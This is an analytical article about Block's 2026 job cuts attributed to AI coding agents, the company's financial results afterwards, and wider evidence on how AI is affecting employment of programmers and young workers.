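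Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Critics also objected that staff sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which no benchmark would include. The figures also cover research tasks, which depend more on judgement than most programming does. Even if the true ratio is only five or ten, a manager who took "27 hours" to mean that an agent could be left alone with three days' worth of work would often be disappointed.

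Horizons are growing, and agents will probably take over more of the checking as well as the coding. But horizons are measured on tasks that somebody has already chosen, described and found a way to score. That preparation is most of the work that Lee's sources said was left for people.

### Whether programmers keep the skills to check

Checking an agent's code depends on knowledge that most programmers gained by writing their own. Sumner had written the original Bun by hand, which helped him see when the translation was wrong. Programmers who start their careers with agents may not get this practice.

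Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write code with a Python library they hadn't used before, and gave half of them an assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The difference was largest on questions about finding and fixing bugs, the skill people most need when checking code. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

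People who asked the assistant to explain the code tended to score better on the quiz than those who only had it produce the answer. The quiz came right after a short task, and the assistant was a chatbot, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who directs agents for five years. Agents may do more harm, because they leave even less for the programmer to work out. Experienced programmers may lose less, since they already know what a fault looks like, but the experiment didn't test them.

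Companies could have beginners fix some bugs by hand, or explain an agent's change before merging it. Both take time that the agent was supposed to save, and a company that has just cut its staff to the minimum may struggle to spare it. A company that hires fewer beginners won't notice the shortage of trained replacements until its experienced reviewers leave.

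## How Block has performed with fewer people

Block has grown about as fast since the February cut as it did just before, and its adjusted profits have risen sharply. Gross profit grew 24% year over year in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 22% in the third quarter of 2026. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out severance and some other costs, nearly doubled from $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $923 million a year later. Losing 4,000 people evidently did no quick damage to the business. The cut's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine, and any contribution from coding agents is harder still.

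### Cash App and Square

The table shows growth over the same quarter a year earlier. Consumer lending is the total Block lent through Cash App and Afterpay, and payment volume is the total value of payments sellers took through Square. The layoffs came two months into the first quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Block's gross profit | Cash App gross profit | Consumer lending | Square gross profit | Square payment volume |
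|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 9% | 10% | 32% | 9% | 7% |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 16% | 40% | 11% | 10% |
| Q3 2025 | 18% | 24% | 51% | 9% | 12% |
| Q4 2025 | 24% | 33% | 69% | 7% | 10% |
| Q1 2026 | 27% | 38% | 82% | 9% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 25% | 31% | 59% | 13% | 13% |
| Q3 2026 | 22% | 27% | 40% | 14% | 14% |

The figures through the first quarter of 2026 come from Block's letter for that quarter, and the second-quarter figures come from the earnings call transcript in Statementdog's *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). For the third quarter, the growth figures for Cash App and Square come from Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026), and those for lending and payment volume come from International Business Times' *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat* (2026).

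Cash App's growth rose and fell with its lending. Its active users grew by only about 4% in the year to September, to 60 million, so most of the extra gross profit came from earning more per user. Cash App's short-term loans expanded so quickly in late 2025 that growth in any later quarter looks slow by comparison, which explains the slowdown since the spring. Ahuja warned investors about this effect in August.

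Square is a better place to look for the effect of faster engineering, because sellers choose it partly for its software. Its gross profit growth doubled from 7% to 14%, but this overstates the improvement, because a change in how Square processed payments had held gross profit back during 2025 and loans to sellers produced much of the growth in early 2026. Growth in payment volume, a steadier measure, rose from 10% to 14% overall and from 7% to just over 10% in the United States.

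Ahuja credited Square's acceleration partly to new features, such as drive-through ordering for fast-food restaurants, and partly to more ways of reaching sellers. Block had been adding field salespeople since 2025, and by August more than 200 outside sales firms were also signing up sellers for Square. In the first quarter, Block spent 22% more on sales and marketing than a year earlier, excluding restructuring costs. The acceleration could therefore have come from small teams shipping useful features quickly, from a larger sales force, or from both.

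### Results against the plan for a larger company

In November 2025, when Block had about 10,000 employees, it was aiming for about $12 billion in gross profit in 2026. It forecast $12.20 billion in February 2026, then raised the forecast three times, reaching $12.63 billion in November. Block therefore expects about 5% more gross profit with fewer employees than it had planned before the layoffs.

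That is strong evidence that Block did not need all 4,000 people to meet its first-year targets, but weak evidence that it did better than it would have without the layoffs, since Block tends to forecast cautiously. It predicted 18% growth for the third quarter and reported 22%. An analyst on the August call said that Block had beaten its forecasts for the past four or five quarters, which includes several before the cut. Consumers were also spending freely, and according to Shaju and Srivastava, the US economy grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace in a year.

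Block expects growth to slow to about 15% in both the fourth quarter and 2027. Management had been forecasting a similar slowdown since before the layoffs, so it would be wrong to blame the smaller staff if growth slows as expected.

### How much of the profit came from the cut

Baller Alert reported that the layoffs would save $800 million to $900 million a year, which is $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income was $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 and had risen by $443 million by the third quarter of 2026. If the reported savings are right, the layoffs explain roughly half of that rise, and adjusted operating income would still have reached about $710 million without them.

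The claimed savings of $850 million are not especially large for the number of people. They come to about $210,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, roughly the median wage in Block's visa applications, which are mostly for engineers. Engineers also receive benefits and shares, so employing one costs more than the wage. Either many of the people who left earned much less than the median, or Block's figure already subtracts some new spending, such as pay rises for those who stayed.

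The next table breaks down the whole rise, using a saving of $210 million and rounding to the nearest $10 million. The last item is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Change between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 | Effect on adjusted operating income |
|---|---|
| Higher gross profit at Cash App | +$450 million |
| Higher losses on loans and payments | −$240 million |
| Higher gross profit at Square | +$140 million |
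| Lower gross profit elsewhere | −$10 million |
| Savings from the cut, at the claimed rate | +$210 million |
| Higher spending on everything else | −$110 million |
| Total | +$440 million |

Lending and the job cuts contributed about equally to the rise in profit, and Square's growth roughly paid for the higher spending elsewhere. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits the rise "almost entirely" to Cash App's lending. That overstates lending's contribution, because gross profit doesn't subtract loan losses, and most of the additional losses probably came from Cash App and Afterpay customers. Even if all of Cash App's growth came from lending, lending contributed about $210 million after those losses.

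Some of that higher spending went on technology. In the first quarter, Block spent more on software and cloud computing but less on product development staff. Other companies have faced similar costs. At a conference in October, Shelagh Glaser, finance chief of the chip-design software company Synopsys, said that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't", Rogelberg reported.

Product development spending was $636 million in the third quarter, only 11% less than a year earlier, although Jennings said that development took the deepest cuts. If pay made up 70% of this budget, and Block dismissed 41% of the people it covered, and those people earned average pay, spending would have fallen by 29%. The smaller drop could be due to AI bills, retention offers like the one Naoko Takeda refused, or Block keeping its most expensive engineers. Spending also rose by 4% from the second quarter,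 when it was $609 million according to Google's financial data, so some of the early saving may already be disappearing.

### Charges that the adjusted figure leaves out

Under standard accounting rules, Block's third-quarter operating income rose by only 5%, from $409 million to $428 million. A $435 million charge accounts for most of the difference from the adjusted figure. 24/7 Wall St. attributes most of that charge to legal contingencies, which are funds set aside for claims a company expects to pay. In the first quarter, $852 million in restructuring and legal charges pushed Block to an operating loss of $172 million.

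*金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news outlet 商傳媒, put the cost of the restructuring at about $495 million, near the top of the range Block gave in February. At the claimed rate of saving, Block would recover that in seven months, so the cut has probably paid for itself already. The $495 million figure also means that at least $357 million of the first-quarter charges had some other cause, presumably mostly legal claims. Such claims often concern conduct from years earlier, so they are weak evidence of whether the smaller staff is making more mistakes.

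Net income rose from $462 million to $566 million. The company's own bitcoin gained $230 million in value during the quarter, compared with $60 million a year earlier, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Without the extra $170 million, net income would probably have fallen slightly.

### Products and service quality

Dorsey's claim in August that Block was shipping faster rested mainly on Buzz and on the rise in features at Square. Block has also released several products for Cash App customers since the cut, including accounts for children aged 6 to 12, small tags for making payments, and mobile phone plans. Payments handled by sellers in Neighborhoods, a rewards programme that connects Cash App users with nearby Square sellers, grew from an annual rate of $320 million in March to more than $1 billion in June.

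These products are real output from a smaller staff, but they can't have contributed much to the results so far. Even $1 billion is about 0.3% of the payments Square handles in a year, and Neighborhoods was already growing before the layoffs. Jennings told Reuters that Block would earn its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Dorsey introduced Builderlab, a paid platform based on Buzz, in November, so any sales of it came too late for results that end in September.

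Block's reliability figures mostly cover the time before the cut. The lower incident rate it reported is for the first quarter of 2026, and eight of that quarter's 13 weeks had passed when Dorsey announced the layoffs. For the two months afterwards, Block wrote that the rate had continued to improve but gave no number. An incident rate also leaves out faults that never become emergencies. If a support chatbot gives a shop owner wrong information about a refund, no engineer gets an urgent call, and only records of complaints and corrected answers would show how often this happens.

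Loan losses are another measure of quality, because they depend on how well Block's software and staff judge who will repay. Losses on loans and payments rose by 66% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while consumer lending rose by 40%. Block lost about $3.17 for every $100 it lent to consumers, up from $2.67. The comparison is rough because the losses include payment fraud and loans to sellers. Block's judgement may not have got worse, since it has been lending to many new borrowers, who default more often than established ones. Ahuja told Reuters that repayment remained strong. The growth in losses has also slowed considerably since the first quarter, as Block predicted.

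Rehiring could show whether Block cut too deeply. Block expanded its field sales team again in the first quarter, but this is not a reversal because the layoffs had largely spared that team. The headcount in Block's next annual report, which should appear in early 2027, will be a better check. If the total is well above 6,000, Block will have either refilled old jobs or created new ones, and readers would need the job titles to tell which. Rehiring many engineers for products that existed before February would be strong evidence against Dorsey's account.

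### The second round of cuts in November

Block reported record adjusted operating income in its third-quarter results and raised its forecast. The next day, it cut jobs in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Financial trouble can't explain those cuts. Dorsey had warned in February about repeated rounds of layoffs, so management must have thought the savings were worth the damage to morale, or that a smaller cut would do less damage.

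One possible reason for the second round of cuts is Block's forecast for 2027. The company expects adjusted operating income to grow by 30%, to $4.58 billion, while gross profit grows by 15%, so its running costs, including loan losses, can rise by only about 9%. Management published that target the day before the job cuts and probably already knew about them. Like the first round, the second may therefore be due partly to better software and partly to a promise to investors.

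In October, Ahuja spoke about agents on organisation charts and also expected employees to be responsible for training and deploying them. Rogelberg reported that agents would "need to be developed over time", with more context and goals that might change. Routine support questions and checks on suspicious payments are obvious jobs for such agents, because they arrive in large numbers and often resemble earlier cases.

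Cutting risk staff while loan losses are growing is risky. If the software that replaces them is worse at spotting fraud or bad borrowers, the extra losses will show up in the 2027 figures. The November cuts are also weak evidence about programmers' jobs, because a company that uses software to answer customers or check payments may need fewer support staff but more engineers to build and maintain that software.

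### Why good results don't settle the argument

Nobody can observe how Block would have done in 2026 with 10,000 people. A fair test would compare Block with a similar payments company that adopted AI agents and kept its staff, and with another that made the same cut without agents. Twitter, which stayed online after its 80% cut, is a crude example of a company that cut staff without agents.

Dorsey's own explanation is consistent with causes other than agents. By December he was blaming a slow chain of command. If that was the main problem, removing layers of managers could have improved Block's results even if its engineers had worked as before.

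Much of what Block earned in 2026 also came from work done before the cut. In the letter that announced the layoffs, Block wrote that its financial performance was "just beginning to reflect" the faster product development of 2025. If improvements take that long to affect gross profit, the larger staff deserves much of the credit for 2026. Block also attributed part of Square's growth in early 2026 to sellers it had signed up in 2025. Dorsey's main example of what a small team can do was Buzz, but he told analysts that Block could release it so quickly only because of what it had built over the previous two years.

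Damage from having too few engineers could be just as slow to appear, and easy to miss at first. Suppose poorly maintained software drove away an extra 2% of Square's sellers over a year, and those sellers were of average size. Square's growth would fall by about two percentage points, from 14% to 12%. In the second quarter, a refund of import tariffs alone changed Square's gross profit growth by that much. An outsider reading Block's accounts would have no reason to suspect a maintenance problem until it got much worse.

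A change to Block's card processing may provide a clearer test of its smaller teams. The company is moving some of the processing from outside partners to its own bank, Square Financial Services, which handled its first Square card transactions in June. Ahuja expects the work to take several years. It involves old systems, regulators and other people's money, and sellers will notice immediately if a payment fails. If Block's small teams finish it on time and without serious outages, that will be much better evidence for Dorsey's case than another year of growth in lending.

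## Whether there is less work for programmers

Block is only one employer, and the programmers it laid off can write software for others. Whether coding agents leave less work for programmers as a whole depends on how much more software people want once it costs less to make. In the United States, employment in coding jobs has kept growing, though much more slowly since ChatGPT appeared, and people trying to start a career have had the most trouble.

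### Why faster programmers need not mean fewer programmers

Suppose each programmer produces *A* times as much as before, and competition makes software companies pass on the full saving, so that the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level. The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, sales rise to *A*^*e* times their old level. Since each programmer now makes *A* times as much, the number of programmers needed changes by a factor of:

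*A*^(*e* − 1)

The table applies this to a 20% gain in output per programmer and to a doubling, the two ends of the plausible range for experienced programmers.

| Elasticity of demand | Software sold if output per programmer doubles | Programmers needed if output per programmer doubles | Programmers needed if it rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 0.91 times |
| 1 | 2 times | No change | No change |
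| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 1.10 times |

If the elasticity is 1, customers spend as much on software in total as before, which pays for the same number of programmers. They spend more if it is above 1 and less if it is below. TPRI, a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues (2026) that demand has been elastic enough in the past for the number of developers to grow as programmers became more productive and software became cheaper and better. But the elasticity could fall once customers have most of the software they can use.

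The formula also assumes that the price falls as fast as output per programmer rises, which is often wrong. Suppose programmers' pay is half the cost of a product, and sales staff, servers and AI bills make up the rest. Doubling the programmers' output then cuts the price by only 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 1.54 times their old level and the company needs 0.77 times as many programmers, compared with 1.41 times under the simple formula. A company with few competitors may not cut its price at all.

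Any new jobs may also come well after the layoffs, because a company can lay people off in a day, while new products and companies take years to grow. The extra software may not create programming jobs if customers can get agents to write it for them.

A single company can also shrink while its industry grows. If Square's software becomes half as expensive to write, shoppers won't make twice as many card payments, so Block may have little use for the extra capacity. Jennings said on The a16z Show that "a given tech company might be way smaller", but that there might be 50 or 100 more tech companies, or new development work in sectors that had never had much. He called this the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

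If three people can build what 14 used to, as in Jennings's own example, there would have to be 4.7 times as many products to employ the same number of people. Demand may well grow that much eventually, but probably not as quickly as a company can reorganise its teams.

### Employment and job postings

Official US statistics count "computer programmers", who mainly write code to someone else's design, separately from "software developers", who also design the software. The programmer category is much smaller and was shrinking long before ChatGPT. A steep fall in its numbers is therefore poor evidence about the profession as a whole, since some of these people may now be doing similar work but counted as developers.

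*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) avoids this problem by grouping all occupations that involve a lot of coding. Crane and Soto, who are Federal Reserve economists, identified these jobs from a government database of occupations and counted the people in them using the monthly household survey. Coders make up about 3.7% of US workers, and the growth rate of their employment has nearly halved since ChatGPT appeared, according to The Decoder.

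Crane and Soto found the slowdown even after controlling for how well coders' industries were doing, so something seems to have affected coding jobs in particular. But they published in March 2026, and most of their data comes from years when programmers used AI for autocomplete and chat. It can't show much about the effect of the agents that persuaded Block's management in December 2025.

Continued job growth does not prove that demand is elastic either. Suppose programming jobs would have grown by 5% a year without AI, because companies wanted more software anyway. If AI raises output per programmer by 5% a year and the elasticity of demand is only 0.5, the number of jobs grows by 1.05 × 1.05^(−0.5) − 1, or about 2.5% a year. AI could therefore halve job growth without any layoffs. If AI raised output per programmer by 10% a year instead, growth would almost stop.

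Job postings respond faster than employment. The job site Indeed publishes an index of US software development postings, set to 100 in February 2020, just before the pandemic. The index was 66.0 in early February 2025 and 72.1 at the start of May 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, put it 27.5% below the pre-pandemic level in June, while postings for all jobs were back to about their pre-pandemic level. Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* extends the comparison to 14 August, when software postings were still much weaker than the rest of the market.

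Employers were therefore advertising about 10% more software jobs in June 2026 than in early 2025, even though agents had improved enormously. If agents had mainly eliminated work, postings should have kept falling. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that software's share of all postings had been rising in most large rich economies, though not in Germany or France. The trend was most consistent in English-speaking countries, which may have adopted agents earlier. That fits the idea that cheaper software creates demand for developers, but a handful of countries is too few to establish this.

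### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated since. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Payroll records have an advantage over job postings, because employers may use AI to post more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill.

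The economists ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could affect, then divided them into fifths. Software developers and computer programmers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

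The gap has widened, though less than the published headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The gap was already 15% in July 2025 by the current, simpler measure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more departures. A hiring freeze hurts beginners most. If a company with 100 programmers loses ten a year and normally replaces them with ten graduates, a one-year freeze shrinks the team by only 10%, but the company hires no graduates that year. Layoff counts don't include this effect because nobody is laid off.

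Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of résumés and job postings by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also found fewer people entering junior roles, and work by Tucker with US government records that suggests the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors, as well as national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on total employment. These findings are compatible, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

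The 19% figure covers many occupations, not just programming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, one estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths barely changed, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. They list software development among the jobs in which young people's employment has fallen substantially, but the same thing is happening to young people in jobs unrelated to programming.

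### Other explanations for the missing beginners

Fortune (2026) reported in June that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap, while others blamed overhiring and remote work. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that earn money only years later, as much software does. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to two papers that date the fall in hiring to after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT, when AI could do very little of anybody's job.

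Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why beginners in jobs exposed to AI did so much worse than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but little exposed to AI. In their August update, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates only changed the estimated gap from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The adjustment relies on how jobs responded to rates before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

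Overhiring is a serious rival explanation, particularly for software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* notes that no other industry hired as frantically in 2022 or cut back as hard in 2024 and 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and still found a 16.6-point gap. They also found that, compared with before the pandemic, exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and lost them by November 2022. A correction of pandemic hiring should have ended there, but exposed jobs fell about 17 points further.

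A change in tax law may also have held back hiring. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. Under the old rule, a startup that took in $1 million and spent it all on American programmers had no profit to tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only 10% of the cost in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work in July 2025, which may have helped software job postings recover. The economists again respond that the gap remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded.

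Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether offshoring or remote work could explain the slower growth by looking at jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller or receptionist. Among young workers, employment also grew more slowly in the jobs in this group that were more exposed to AI, and employers can't easily move these jobs to another country. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, concluded that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer juniors among new hires. The disagreement probably comes from differences in the data and remains unresolved.

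These answers work for exposed jobs in general but are much weaker for programmers. A test that leaves out programmers can't rule out that taxes or overhiring hurt them, and a test on receptionists can't rule out that companies moved programming work abroad. Taxes, overhiring, offshoring and AI may all have hurt young programmers at the same time.

The hardest objection to answer is that the estimated gap may reflect education rather than AI. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer clearly different from zero. The economists reply that AI may hurt graduates' job prospects more because language models are best at the written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect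 they want to measure. But the pandemic also disrupted schooling, so some of these graduates may have been less prepared for work.

The ADP sample also looks unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in this sample and 2.2 points in a large government survey, where it could not be distinguished from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Many programmers work in these industries, so the sample is probably a better guide to their prospects than to those of the whole economy.

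Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August update, that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause of the employment gap. They also reported that improvements to their data had made the estimates that adjust for each firm's hiring less stable. AI plausibly caused part of the gap, and it explains the gap's growth since 2024 better than interest rates do, but nobody has shown how large that part is.

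### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Block's February cut accounts for about 3% of the cuts attributed to AI.

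Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary widely. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a record 38,579 in May, only 1,265 in October, and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can evidently raise one month's total enough to look like the start of a wave of layoffs.

The November figure also included companies outside the technology industry. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030, and few of those workers are likely to be programmers.

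Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs keep a similar count, which reached 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That averages about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.6 million people US employers laid off in September 2026. The count includes only companies that announced layoffs and named AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But it includes any employer that used AI as an excuse for ordinary cost cutting. As of June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

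Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they do little to help laid-off programmers.

Announced job cuts have risen in technology while falling across all industries combined. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 178,450 technology cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up 16% from a year earlier. Financial technology, a separate category, had 15,034, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Cuts in all industries fell by 41% to 692,510, but much of that drop reflects the huge government cuts of 2025. Excluding government, they fell by a little under a quarter. The figures don't separate programmers from other staff, so they can't show how many programmers lost their jobs.

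### Dorsey's forecast after nine months

In February, Dorsey predicted that most companies would make changes like Block's within a year. With less than three months left, companies in general are nowhere near doing so. US payrolls cover about 160 million jobs. If companies with half of those jobs had each cut 40% of their staff, about 32 million people would have been laid off. Employers announced fewer than 700,000 cuts, for all reasons, in the first 11 months of the year.

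Most companies don't use AI yet, so they can't have reorganised around agents. Only 25% of US workplaces use AI for any business purpose, according to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites, and another 28% expect to within six months.

Dorsey's forecast looks somewhat more accurate for technology companies, where AI use is above 60% in computing and publishing. 中财网 names Snap, which runs the Snapchat app, and Atlassian, which makes software for teams, alongside Block as companies that announced large cuts because of AI. More than half of the listed US technology companies that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls. But mentioning them is far from cutting 40% of staff, and Dorsey's forecast was about most companies across the economy.

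Software postings rose, so other employers must meanwhile have been looking for more engineers. Blumenfeld also reports that announced hiring plans across all industries were up 36% for the year. Block and its imitators therefore seem to be a minority even in the industry where agents are most useful.

Goldman's economists think the layoffs have been delayed. They wrote in their outlook for 2027 that 2026 had begun with fears of an AI-driven wave, "but the layoff rate instead remained historically low", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. Goldman expects companies to hire and fire few people again in 2027, with AI displacing more workers after that.

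The political writer Richard Hanania offered a different explanation, that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to their output, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong. That may be true of some offices, but a simpler explanation for programmers is that few companies have evidence that 60% of their engineers could do the work of all of them.

### Which programmers have gained and lost

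Beginners have lost the most. They have fewer junior jobs to apply for, and according to Goldman, unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers overall. There is strong evidence that beginners have fallen behind, since payroll, résumé and government data are mostly consistent, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT was released, though the difference has since shrunk. Companies may have stopped hiring the beginners they would have paid least, which would raise average pay even if no individual developer earned more.

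The effect of AI on employment may depend more on how people use it than on whether they use it. The same economists used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that separates users who hand over a task from those who work through it with the model. Young people's employment fell further in occupations where handing over tasks was more common. In an occupation where it was one standard deviation more common than average, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, but almost unchanged among those over 40. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

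This could be bad for experienced programmers, since people use coding agents to hand over whole tasks. The classification counts asking Claude to fix an error in a script as handing over, and agents have extended this to whole features. But employment has also grown faster for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Programmers use such knowledge to decide how the parts of a program should fit together. Experienced programmers appear to have kept their jobs so far, though the figures for older workers cover all exposed occupations and may hide losses among programmers.

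People who build AI systems have probably gained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for writing and translation fell sharply. This is an early result from a small part of the market. Prospects are presumably worse for people who mainly turn other people's designs into code, since AI agents do that part of the job best, but the number of people in those jobs was falling anyway.

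Experienced workers also have more to lose if they are laid off. People who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to Goldman research that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Few have had to search so far because layoffs have been rare, but there has been no recession since coding agents came into use. In the past, the share of Americans in routine jobs fell mainly during recessions (in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and did not recover afterwards.
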